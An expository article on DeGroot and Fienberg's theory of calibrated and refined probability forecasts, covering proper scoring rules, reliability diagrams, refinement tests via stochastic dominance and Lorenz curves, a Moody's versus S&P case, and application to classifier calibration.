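# Calibration and refinement: DeGroot and Fienberg's theory of probability forecasts and its use for machine-learning classifiers

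## Probability forecasts and how they are scored

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event before the outcome is known. Weather services publish them daily as chances of rain, doctors give them for diagnoses, economists give them for price rises, and computer programs that label images or answer questions now produce them in large numbers. One outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good, because it may rain on a day with a 30% chance of rain even if the forecast was sound. A long record is better evidence. If a forecaster said 30% on a thousand days, rain should have fallen on about three hundred of them. A forecaster whose record passes this check at every probability they use is called *calibrated*, or *reliable* in meteorology.

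Between 1982 and 1986 the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg showed how to rank forecasters who are all calibrated, and how the usual scores split into a part for calibration and a part for everything else. Machine-learning researchers later used calibration to test whether a neural network's output probabilities can be taken literally.

### The forecaster's record

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider a forecaster who must state each day a probability $x$ of rain at a fixed place during a fixed period, where "rain" means at least a certain amount. The event has to be this definite because its definition can affect how well calibrated the forecasts look. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes about 6,100 rain forecasts made in Hartford, Connecticut, some for six-hour periods and some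 for twelve. It was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of less than 0.01 inches as rain. Their six-hour probabilities were too high if traces were excluded, and their twelve-hour probabilities were too low if traces were counted. The six-hour forecasts with traces counted and the twelve-hour forecasts with traces excluded looked very well calibrated.

Two functions describe the record. The *forecast distribution* $\nu(x)$ is the share of days on which the forecaster states $x$. The *observed frequency* $\rho(x)$ is the share of those days on which it rained. Together they give the *base rate*, the overall share of wet days:

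$$\mu = \sum_x \nu(x)\,\rho(x).$$

The forecaster is calibrated if $\rho(x) = x$ for every $x$ with $\nu(x) > 0$. DeGroot and Fienberg allow $\nu$ and $\rho$ to be read as limiting frequencies over an infinite sequence of days, as frequencies over a finite sequence, or as the subjective probabilities of an observer who is comparing forecasters. They adopt the observer's probabilities, but the algebra is the same for all three, and frequencies are the easiest to picture.

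Here is a small record, of a forecaster who only ever says 0.2 or 0.8.

| Forecast $x$ | Days | Wet days | $\nu(x)$ | $\rho(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 35 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All days | 100 | 50 | 1 | $\mu = 0.5$ |

If these proportions would hold over a much longer run, so that luck does not explain them, the forecaster is not calibrated. It rained more often than stated on the 0.2 days and less often on the 0.8 days. Both forecasts lean in the right direction but are too extreme, which is one form of overconfidence. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 on the same days would have been calibrated. A forecast of 0.5 every day would also have been calibrated, but it would not help anyone who already knows the base rate, which is why calibrated forecasters still need to be ranked.

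### Two scores

A score assigns a number to each forecast once the outcome is in, and the forecaster's overall score is the average. Take scores as losses, so that lower is better (DeGroot and Fienberg use the opposite sign and speak of maximising). Write $L_1(x)$ for the loss from saying $x$ on a day that turns out wet and $L_0(x)$ for the loss on a day that stays dry. The average over the record is

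$$S = \sum_x \nu(x)\,\bigl[\rho(x)\,L_1(x) + (1-\rho(x))\,L_0(x)\bigr],$$

so anyone who knows $\nu$ and $\rho$ can work out any score of this kind without going back to the individual days.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for rain and 0 for no rain:

$$L_1(x) = (1-x)^2, \qquad L_0(x) = x^2.$$

Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. His version adds up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so its values are twice as large as those of the form now common for two-outcome events. The *logarithmic score*, which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1952, is

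$$L_1(x) = -\ln x, \qquad L_0(x) = -\ln(1-x).$$

In the 100-day record, the Brier score for the 0.2 days is $0.3 \times 0.64 + 0.7 \times 0.04 = 0.22$. By symmetry, the 0.8 days have the same score, so the overall score is also 0.22. The logarithmic score is $0.3 \times 1.609 + 0.7 \times 0.223 = 0.639$. Forecasting 0.5 every day would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.693.

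The two scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. Suppose it rains after a forecast of 0.01. The Brier loss is 0.980 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. If the forecast had been 0.001, the Brier loss would have been only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the logarithmic loss would have been 6.9. The Brier loss for a single day is never more than 1, whereas the logarithmic loss is infinite if it rains after a forecast of exactly 0, and so is the forecaster's average loss over any record that includes that day.

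### Why the choice of score matters

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is $p$ and announces $x$. Under this belief, the expected loss is $p\,L_1(x) + (1-p)\,L_0(x)$. The score is *proper* if $x = p$ minimizes the expected loss for every $p$, and *strictly proper* if no other $x$ minimizes it. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who wants to minimize expected loss will therefore announce the probability they believe.

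For the Brier score, expanding the squares gives

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $x$, and the square is zero only at $x = p$, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

For the logarithmic score, differentiate the expected loss with respect to $x$:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\bigl[-p\ln x - (1-p)\ln(1-x)\bigr] = \frac{x-p}{x(1-x)}.$$

This is negative for $x$ below $p$ and positive for $x$ above it, so the expected loss falls until $x$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards. If $p$ is 0 or 1, the expected loss has its only minimum at that endpoint. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

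It is easy to write down a score that looks just as sensible and fails. Take the absolute difference, with $L_1(x) = 1-x$ and $L_0(x) = x$. The expected loss is now

$$p(1-x) + (1-p)x = p + (1-2p)\,x,$$

a straight line in $x$. If $p$ is above one half the line slopes down, and the best announcement is 1. If $p$ is below one half, the best announcement is 0. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

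The 100-day record shows how much damage this does. Keep the two groups of 50 days as they are and vary only what the forecaster says on them:

| Stated on the two groups of days | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 (calibrated) | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (the actual record) | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

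Both proper scores put the calibrated numbers first and the claims of certainty last. The absolute difference turns the order upside down.

DeGroot and Fienberg's example of an improper rule is an exponential rule under which the best announcement is the log-odds, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. Losses of $e^{-x/2}$ on a wet day and $e^{x/2}$ on a dry one, for an announcement $x$, have this property. A forecaster who believes 0.7 would announce 0.85, and one who believes 0.9 would announce 2.2, which is not a probability. This distortion is milder than that of the absolute difference, because each belief leads to a different announcement and anyone who knows the rule can recover the belief. Under the absolute difference, forecasters who believe 0.6 and 0.99 would both announce 1, so no one could recover their beliefs from the announcement.

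DeGroot and Fienberg see little reason to think that forecasters try to optimise a score, and they want scores mainly for comparing forecasters. But informal incentives can influence forecasts as a score would. In 1951 Williams had eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City attach probabilities to 1,095 precipitation forecasts, and these probabilities were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have been hedging. People complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one, so their complaints amount to an improper score.

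### How good forecasters turned out to be

Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way long before there was a theory of it. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every prediction should include a number showing how certain the forecaster was, and he reported on 1,951 predictions of his own. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 98.5% of the predictions he marked "almost certain" came true, as did 93.8% of those with "normal probability" and 78.7% of those marked "doubtful". Historians long considered this the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, but Murphy (1998) reports in *The early history of probability forecasts* that parts of the rationale are older.

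Brier's score gave the field a common measure. The US National Weather Service used a slightly modified version, published by Sanders in 1963, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988). In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, one of which measures calibration. By then there were many forecasts to score, because American forecasters had been giving the public rain probabilities nationwide since 1965, as Winkler and Murphy (1975) note in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*.

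Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) is the usual reference for the claim that weather forecasters are calibrated. It describes results from routine forecasting and experiments in the United States. The forecasters gave subjective probabilities, meaning their own judgement rather than the raw output of a formula, for precipitation and for ranges of the day's highest and lowest temperatures. For example, a forecaster might give a 75% probability that the maximum in Denver will lie between 63 and 67°F. Murphy and Winkler concluded that forecasters can produce such probabilities reliably.

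In a separate, earlier set of Weather Bureau data, from April 1967 to March 1968, Lichtenstein and colleagues report a mean absolute gap of only 0.03 between stated probability and observed frequency. This figure covers more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately after the forecast was made. Smaller, earlier studies had found worse calibration. Murphy attributed the improvement to years of practice with probabilities and to the use of real forecasts made on the job, whereas some of the older data came from experiments.

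People without that practice do much worse. Hazard and Peterson gave forty members of the armed forces fifty questions with two possible answers, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. Each person picked an answer and stated a probability of at least 0.5 that it was right. They were substantially overconfident, getting fewer answers right than their probabilities implied. Lichtenstein got much the same calibration curve from nineteen employees of a research institute, as did Phillips and Wright from British undergraduates with different questions.

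People did even worse when estimating ranges for unknown quantities. When they gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, between 20 and 50% of true values fell outside.

Task difficulty and the choice of questions both complicate this evidence. Oskamp asked psychology undergraduates to judge from personality profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. In their first session they were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. But on the easy profiles, the undergraduates and the clinicians who did the same task were underconfident, with 87% right and an average confidence of 83%. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warn that a study with only a few items may include mostly questions that mislead people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and no one can look calibrated on those.

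Feedback seems to improve calibration. Adams and Adams had fourteen people classify pairs of words as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their own calibration results after each of five sessions. By the fifth day, the gap between confidence and accuracy had shrunk by 48% on average. In a control group of six, who got no such feedback, the gap grew by 36%.

### The reliability diagram

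What Adams and Adams showed their subjects included a graph, and graphs of this type are still the standard way to look at calibration. The recipe in Lichtenstein and colleagues has hardly changed since:

1. Collect many forecasts whose outcomes are known.
2. Sort them into groups, usually by range, so that for instance everything from 0.60 to 0.69 goes together.
3. For each group, compute the proportion of events that happened.
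4. Plot that proportion, on the vertical axis, against the group's average forecast on the horizontal axis.

A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The 100-day record gives one point above the diagonal, at (0.2, 0.3), and one below it, at (0.8, 0.7). A line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence in both directions. Root found this pattern in 4,138 real precipitation forecasts in 1962. Williams's forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at nearly every forecast probability, so their curve runs below the diagonal for most of its length.

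The choice of groups in step 2 changes how the diagram looks. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* with 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck tabulated in 1920. With ten groups, some points are clearly off the diagonal. For example, rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%. With only two groups, most of this detail disappears. Very narrow groups each hold too few forecasts for their proportions to be reliable.

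The points also leave out $\nu(x)$, how often the forecaster used each probability, so the diagram can mislead. In the Weather Bureau data, the curve gets visibly worse for periods further ahead, but the mean absolute gap rises only from 0.03 to 0.05. Forecasters rarely gave high probabilities that far in advance, so the worst-looking points represent few forecasts. Many diagrams therefore include a histogram of the forecasts underneath.

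The reliability diagram is older than DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 article in *The Statistician*, "The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters", which machine-learning papers commonly cite as its source. Adams and Adams were handing out such curves in 1958, and Lichtenstein and colleagues printed a series of them in 1976, for both weather forecasters and laboratory subjects. Dawid defined the "empirical calibration curve" and its diagonal in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Silva Filho and colleagues cite Murphy and Winkler when they introduce the term "reliability diagram". It is unsettled who drew the first one. Hallenbeck's table of 1920 has all the numbers needed for a diagram, and a drawing older than 1958 may well exist.

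DeGroot and Fienberg's technical report of September 1983, which proves and extends results from the article, contains the two functions $\nu$ and $\rho$ but no diagram. A reliability diagram plots $\rho(x)$ against $x$, with $\nu(x)$ as the histogram below, so it is reasonable to cite them for the notation but wrong to cite them for the diagram itself.

### From forecasters to classifiers

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of $K$ classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they reach their answer in two steps. The network first computes one real number per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called *logits*, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The *softmax function* then turns these into probabilities:

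$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, which also appeared under the exponential rule. Engineers usually train the network to lower its logarithmic score, called cross-entropy loss, on labelled examples.

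The definitions carry over directly. An input takes the place of a day, and the classifier's output probability takes the place of the forecast. In the notation of Silva Filho and colleagues, a two-class classifier $f$ is calibrated if

$$P\bigl(Y = + \mid f(X) = s\bigr) = s \quad \text{for every } s,$$

which is $\rho(s) = s$ again: of the emails to which a filter gives a 70% chance of being spam, 70% should be spam. Softmax does not bring this about. It guarantees that the outputs are positive and add up to 1, and nothing further. Double the three logits above and the classes stay in the same order, so the classifier makes exactly the same predictions, but the top probability goes from 0.67 to 0.87. At most one of those two numbers can match how often the prediction is right.

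## Comparing calibrated forecasters by refinement

DeGroot and Fienberg call a forecaster who states the base rate every day well calibrated but useless. A forecaster who says only 0 or 1 and is always right is also calibrated, and so are many forecasters in between. *Assessing Probability Assessors* (1982) proposes ranking them by whether adding noise to one forecaster's statements could produce a record like another's.

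Four calibrated forecasters, at a place where the base rate is 0.5, will serve as examples.

| Forecaster | Forecasts, with the share of days on which they make each |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 (50%), 0.8 (50%) |
| B | 0.3 (50%), 0.7 (50%) |
| C | 0.1 (50%), 0.9 (50%) |
| D | 0 (15%), 0.5 (70%), 1 (15%) |

Because $\rho(x) = x$ for all four forecasters, the forecast distribution $\nu$ completely describes each one. Comparing calibrated forecasters therefore means comparing distributions on $[0, 1]$ that have the same mean $\mu$.

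### Simulating one forecaster from another

Suppose an announcer hears C's forecast each morning and then says either 0.3 or 0.7. With probability 0.75, the announcer turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3. Otherwise, the announcer turns 0.9 into 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.7.

Over 400 days, C says 0.9 on 200 days, of which 180 are wet, and 0.1 on 200 days, of which 20 are wet. On average, the announcer says 0.7 on 150 of the 0.9 days (135 wet) and 50 of the 0.1 days (5 wet). It rains on 140 of these 200 days, or 70%. By symmetry, it rains on 30% of the days when the announcer says 0.3. The announcer's forecasts have the same distribution as B's and are just as well calibrated, but they need not match B's on any particular day. DeGroot (1987) points out in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* that the simulation has B's statistical properties but does not recover B's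 actual predictions.

The general definition replaces the coin-flipping by a *stochastic transformation* $h(y \mid x)$, the probability of announcing $y$ after hearing $x$. These probabilities add up to 1 over $y$ for each $x$. C is *at least as refined* as B if some $h$ gives the announcements the same frequencies as B's,

$$\sum_x h(y \mid x)\,\nu_C(x) = \nu_B(y) \quad \text{for every } y,$$

and also leaves them calibrated:

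$$\sum_x h(y \mid x)\,x\,\nu_C(x) = y\,\nu_B(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The left side of the calibration condition is the share of all days that are wet and get the announcement $y$. In the example, for $y = 0.7$, this share is $0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, which equals $0.7 \times 0.5$, as required.

The definition needs the calibration condition. Without it, an announcer who listened to B could turn every 0.3 into 0.1 and every 0.7 into 0.9. This would match how often C gives each forecast, but it would rain on 30% of the 0.1 days. With the condition, no $h$ leads from B to C, because noise can only pull calibrated forecasts towards the base rate. The days with any given announcement are a mixture of B's 0.3 days and 0.7 days, so the frequency of rain on them stays between 0.3 and 0.7.

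The order is transitive, because an announcer can add noise twice. Keeping C's direction with probability 0.875 simulates A, and keeping A's direction with probability 5/6 simulates B. So C is more refined than A, A is more refined than B, and C is therefore more refined than B. The forecaster who always says $\mu$ is the least refined, since an announcer can simulate them from any other forecaster by ignoring the forecast. The forecaster who is always right is the most refined, because an announcer who knows whether it will rain can simulate any calibrated forecaster by drawing $y$ with probability $y\,\nu(y)/\mu$ on wet days and $(1-y)\,\nu(y)/(1-\mu)$ on dry days.

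### Why every decision maker prefers the more refined forecaster

DeGroot and Fienberg had adapted an idea from David Blackwell, who asked in 1951 and 1953 when one statistical experiment is better than another whatever its results are for. In Blackwell's sense, an experiment is a signal whose distribution depends on an unknown state. A rain forecast fits this description, with the weather as the state and the forecast as the signal. On wet and dry days respectively, the distributions of the signal are

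$$f(x \mid 1) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\nu(x)}{\mu}, \qquad f(x \mid 0) = \frac{(1-\rho(x))\,\nu(x)}{1-\mu}.$$

One forecaster is *sufficient* for another if a single $h$ turns the first forecaster's distributions into the second's on both wet and dry days. The announcer must use the same $h$ on both because he doesn't know which sort of day it is. For example, C says 0.9 on 90% of wet days. The announcer says 0.7 on 75% of those days and on 25% of the other wet days, which is $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$ of all wet days, the same as B.

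For calibrated forecasters, sufficiency and refinement are the same relation. Multiplying the wet-day equation by $\mu$ gives the calibration condition, because $\rho(x) = x$. Multiplying the dry-day equation by $1-\mu$ and adding it to the first result gives the frequency condition. The steps are reversible, so the two conditions also imply sufficiency. Sufficiency also applies to uncalibrated forecasters. Someone who says 0.2 and 0.8 when the observed frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7 gives as much information as B, because a listener can relabel the forecasts as 0.3 and 0.7.

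Blackwell's theorem links sufficiency to decisions. Suppose C is sufficient for B, and a person has a rule for acting on B's forecasts. If they hear C's forecasts instead, they can add the noise that makes them equivalent to B's and follow the same rule. They will do as well on average as they did with B, and they may do better by using C's forecasts directly. This holds for any set of actions and any preferences. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the converse, which is harder to prove: if C is not sufficient for B, there is some decision for which B's forecasts give better results on average.

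For a concrete decision, take a grower who can cover a crop at a cost of $t$ and loses 1 if rain falls on it uncovered. With a calibrated forecast $x$, the grower should cover the crop when $x$ is above $t$. Compared with never covering it, the average saving is

$$V(t) = \sum_x \nu(x)\,\max(x-t,\,0).$$

If covering costs 0.4, the grower saves 0.25 a day with C's forecasts and 0.15 with B's. If it costs 0.2, B's forecasts always exceed the cost, so the grower covers the crop every day and saves 0.30, which they could have done without any forecast. C's forecasts save them 0.35. If covering costs 0.95, neither forecaster saves them anything. B's forecasts never save more than C's, whatever the cost of covering.

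### Tests of refinement

Searching for a suitable $h$ is awkward, but several equivalent tests avoid it. One uses convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. C is at least as refined as B if and only if

$$\sum_x c(x)\,\nu_C(x) \;\ge\; \sum_y c(y)\,\nu_B(y)$$

for every continuous convex function $c$, by a result that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya published in 1929.

Half of the proof shows why noise matters. When the announcer says $y$, C's forecast was $x$ with probability $h(y \mid x)\,\nu_C(x)/\nu_B(y)$. The calibration condition makes $y$ the average of these values of $x$. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so $c(y)$ is at most the average of $c(x)$ over the days with announcement $y$. Multiplying by $\nu_B(y)$ and summing over $y$ gives the test. Economists call C's distribution a *mean-preserving spread* of B's. For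 the converse, that the inequality implies an $h$ exists, QuantEcon relies on Strassen's 1965 theorem.

Every convex function of the forecast $x$ is a straight line plus a weighted mixture of functions of the form $\max(x-t,0)$. The straight line has the same average for all calibrated forecasters with the same base rate, so only the functions $\max(x-t,0)$ need checking. C is therefore at least as refined as B exactly when $V(t)$, the average of $\max(x-t,0)$, is at least as large under C as under B for every $t$.

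DeGroot and Eriksson (1985), in *Probability Forecasting, Stochastic Dominance, and the Lorenz Curve*, put this in a form familiar from economics. Let $F(t)$ be the share of days with a forecast of $t$ or less. The condition is

$$\int_0^s F_C(t)\,dt \;\ge\; \int_0^s F_B(t)\,dt \quad \text{for } 0 \le s \le 1,$$

which is *second-degree stochastic dominance*. The integral equals $V(s) + s - \mu$, so this is the growers' test again. If forecasters may use only a fixed list of values $x_0 < x_1 < \dots < x_k$, running from 0 to 1, it reduces to $k-1$ sums:

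$$\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} (x_j - x_i)\,\bigl[\nu_C(x_i) - \nu_B(x_i)\bigr] \ge 0 \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, k-1.$$

DeGroot and Eriksson's other test uses the *Lorenz curve*, which economists draw to show how unequally a population shares its income. For a forecaster, the curve shows the share of all rain days that fall in the 10% of days with the lowest forecasts, the lowest 20%, and so on. The more refined forecaster has the lower curve at every point. Krämer and Neumärker (2016), in *Comparing Default Predictions in the Rating Industry for Different Sets of Obligors*, note that a curve far from the diagonal is good here, the reverse of the usual judgement about incomes.

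| Forecaster | Rain days in the lowest 15% of days | In the lowest 50% | In the lowest 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| C | 3% | 10% | 73% |
| A | 6% | 20% | 76% |
| B | 9% | 30% | 79% |
| D | 0% | 35% | 70% |
| Always 0.5 | 15% | 50% | 85% |

The curves are straight between these points except for a bend at 50%, which the middle column shows, so the table is enough to compare any two of the four lettered forecasters. C's curve is below A's, which is below B's.

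DeGroot and Fienberg extended the definition of refinement, its link to sufficiency and the convex-function test to events with more than two outcomes, but they found no set of sums as simple as the one for two outcomes.

### Forecasters that refinement cannot rank

D's curve crosses those of A, B and C. Fewer rain days fall in the lowest 15% of D's forecasts than in the lowest 15% of A's, but more fall in the lowest half. Neither A nor D is more refined than the other, so refinement is only a *partial order*.

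If covering the crop costs a grower 0.5, A's forecasts save 0.15 a day and D's save 0.075. If it costs 0.9, A never gives a high enough probability to justify covering, while D's certain forecasts still save 0.015. A is the better forecaster for costs between about 0.286 and 0.714, and D is better outside that range, except at 0 and 1, where no forecast helps. D is therefore more useful to someone who must be very sure before acting or before deciding not to act.

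Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, compare two forecasters by the largest advantage each has over the other in any decision, with a limit on how much the payoff of any single action can depend on the outcome. For calibrated forecasters, this advantage is twice the largest gap between the integrals in the stochastic dominance test. A's largest advantage over D is 0.15, at $t = 0.5$, and D's largest advantage over A is 0.06, at $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.8$. One forecaster is at least as refined as another when the other's largest advantage over it is zero.

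Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, report that Lorenz curves that never cross are very rare in practice. For curves that cross once, they prove weaker results that give one predictor the lower loss under a restricted class of scores.

### How proper scores complete the order

A score gives every forecaster a number, so it can rank A against D. For a calibrated forecaster, the average loss is

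$$\sum_x \nu(x)\,e(x), \qquad e(x) = x\,L_1(x) + (1-x)\,L_0(x).$$

For the Brier score $e(x) = x(1-x)$, and for the logarithmic score $e(x) = -x\ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x)$.

If one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, it has the lower average loss under every strictly proper score, unless the two forecast distributions are identical. Propriety makes $e(x)$ the minimum of the expected losses $x\,L_1(z) + (1-x)\,L_0(z)$ over all possible announcements $z$. Each of these losses is a straight line in $x$, so their minimum is concave, and strict propriety rules out any straight stretch in it. Therefore $-e$ is strictly convex, and the result follows from the convex-function test.

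| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| A | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.175 | 0.485 |
| B | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Both scores put C above A and A above B, as they must. They disagree about A and D.

The two scores rank the forecasters differently because they weight decisions differently. Delong and Wüthrich write any loss of this kind as a weighted sum of elementary losses, one for each threshold $t$. For a wet-or-dry event, the elementary loss is $1-t$ for rain after a forecast of $t$ or below, and $t$ for a dry day after a forecast above $t$, which are the grower's regrets. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights them in proportion to $1/(t(1-t))$, which is 4 at $t = 0.5$ but about 11 at $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.9$. D's advantage lies at extreme thresholds, so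 D has the better logarithmic score. Neither ranking is more correct in general, but someone who knew which decisions the forecasts would serve could choose weights to suit them.

### Separate comparisons on wet and dry days

In 1983 Vardeman and Meeden suggested comparing forecasters on wet days and dry days separately. Forecaster A *rain-dominates* forecaster B if A's forecasts tend to be higher on wet days, meaning that they fall at or below any given threshold no more often than B's do. Similarly, A *dry-dominates* B if A's forecasts tend to be lower on dry days. If both forecasters are calibrated, either kind of domination implies that A is at least as refined as B.

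But a more refined forecaster does not always rain-dominate a less refined one. C is more refined than B but does not rain-dominate it, because C forecasts 0.1 on a tenth of wet days and B never forecasts below 0.3. C cannot avoid this and stay calibrated, since calibration requires rain on some of the days when C forecasts 0.1. *Partial orderings of default predictions* similarly finds that, for credit ratings, the calibration requirement conflicts with some orders of this type.

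Domination is more useful when calibration fails. Vardeman and Meeden call a forecaster *semi-calibrated* if $\rho(x)$ never falls as $x$ rises, meaning that rain is at least as frequent after higher forecasts. If two forecasters are semi-calibrated and one dominates the other on both wet and dry days, the first is sufficient for the second. For example, suppose two forecasters each say 0.2 on half of all days and 0.8 on the other half. The observed frequencies of rain after these forecasts are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first forecaster, and 0.3 and 0.7 for the second. Both are semi-calibrated, but neither is calibrated. The first says 0.8 on 90% of wet days and 0.2 on 90% of dry days, compared with 70% for the second, so the first is sufficient for the second.

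### A case from credit ratings

Krämer and Güttler (2003), in *Comparing the accuracy of default predictions in the rating industry*, used these orders to compare Moody's and S&P, two agencies that grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Their sample was 1,927 borrowers whom both agencies had rated at the end of 1998, with 209 defaults by the end of 2002.

If equivalent grades mean equal probabilities of default, Moody's ratings implied an overall default rate of 11.80% and S&P's implied 9.89% for the same borrowers, so the two agencies could not both be calibrated. Krämer and Güttler therefore replaced each grade with the default rate observed in it, which makes both agencies calibrated by construction. The integrals in the stochastic dominance test then crossed, so neither agency was more refined than the other.

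Moody's had the better Brier score (0.0660 against 0.0686) and the better logarithmic score (0.2005 against 0.2056), but S&P did slightly better under an asymmetric version of the logarithmic score. Krämer and Güttler explain that when neither forecaster is more refined than the other, some pair of proper scores will always disagree about which is better. Neither agency dominated the other either, because Moody's gave worse grades to the borrowers who defaulted, while S&P gave better grades to those who survived. This suggests that Moody's was stricter with everyone.

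It is hard to test whether these differences are due to chance. A standard test of the difference in Brier scores gives a value of 3.78, which would normally be highly significant, but the test assumes that borrowers default independently, and they do not. Of the 209 defaults, 128 came in 2001 and 2002.

Krämer and Neumärker later compared the agencies' published ten-year default rates and found that Moody's had the lower Lorenz curve throughout. However, the agencies had rated different borrowers, with average default rates of 15.43% for Moody's and 12.74% for S&P, so refinement in its original sense does not apply. S&P had a slightly better Brier score, 0.0948 against 0.0950, but a good score is easier to get when borrowers rarely default, because a forecaster who always predicts a low base rate will have a small loss. To adjust for this, Krämer and Neumärker measured how much of the base-rate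 forecaster's loss each agency removed, and got 27% for Moody's and 15% for S&P.

### Two imprecise experts who know everything together

Refinement compares forecasters one at a time, which can hide a lot. DeGroot gives an example with two experts who only forecast probabilities of 1/4 or 3/4.

| First expert | Second expert | Share of days | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | always |
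| 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 | never |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | never |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 | always |

The first expert says 3/4 on 12/16 of days, and it rains on three quarters of those days, or 9/16 of all days. They say 1/4 on the other 4/16 of days, and it rains on one quarter of those, or 1/16 of all days. So the first expert is calibrated, and by symmetry the second is too. Each expert's forecasts are fairly vague, with a Brier score of 0.1875. But anyone who hears both forecasts knows for certain whether it will rain, because it rains exactly when the experts agree.

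The two experts have the same forecast distribution, so they are equally refined, and many single forecasters would rank above either of them. Refinement does not measure what the two know jointly, because that depends on how their forecasts occur together. DeGroot and Fienberg show that a second forecast adds no information when the frequency of rain given both forecasts equals the frequency given the first alone. Here the second forecast does add information, because the frequency is 1/4 or 3/4 given one forecast and 0 or 1 given both.

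Simple ways of combining the forecasts would waste this information. The average of the two is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and it always rains when the average is 1/4 and never when it is 1/2. Picking one expert at random each day keeps the forecasts calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg show that such a mixture is never more refined than both experts. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* notes that published consensus forecasts of economic growth and unemployment are usually averages, though averages need not be efficient.

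Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, argues that refinement can differ only between forecasters who use different evidence. If two forecasters see the same air pressure and the probability of rain at that pressure is 0.7, both should say 0.7, and one who says 1 is not calibrated. This argument assumes that different evidence always leads to a different forecast. Without that assumption the conclusion fails, because a forecaster who reads the barometer but ignores it and repeats the base rate is calibrated, yet less refined than a colleague who uses the same reading. A difference in refinement can therefore come from better evidence or from better use of it.

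### Whose probabilities are they?

All of this takes $\nu$ and $\rho$ as given, but their meaning depends on which of the three readings one adopts, a distinction DeGroot and Fienberg credit to DeGroot and Eriksson. As long-run frequencies, they are facts about the forecaster that nobody fully observes. As frequencies in a finite record, they are observable, but luck affects them, and Krämer and Güttler could make both agencies calibrated just by relabelling the grades. As an observer's beliefs, they exist even before the forecaster has a record, but may differ between observers.

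*Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986) considers a decision maker who knows little about a single event and asks an expert for its probability. With only one event, there is no record to consult. The article suggests that calibration and refinement cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker.

In his 1987 paper, DeGroot in effect accepts this and builds it into the definitions. An expert, for a given person, is someone whose probability that person would adopt unchanged. They would do so if they believed that the expert had all of their relevant information, and perhaps more, and processed it as they would. Calibration is then part of the definition of an expert, and $\nu$ is the person's own distribution for what the expert will say. A useless expert is one who is sure to repeat the person's existing probability. DeGroot acknowledges that two advisers pose a difficulty,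 because a person might be willing to adopt either one's forecast if it were the only one available, but after hearing one they would usually want to combine it with the other's rather than replace it. In the two-expert example, adopting the second forecast unchanged would be a mistake every day.

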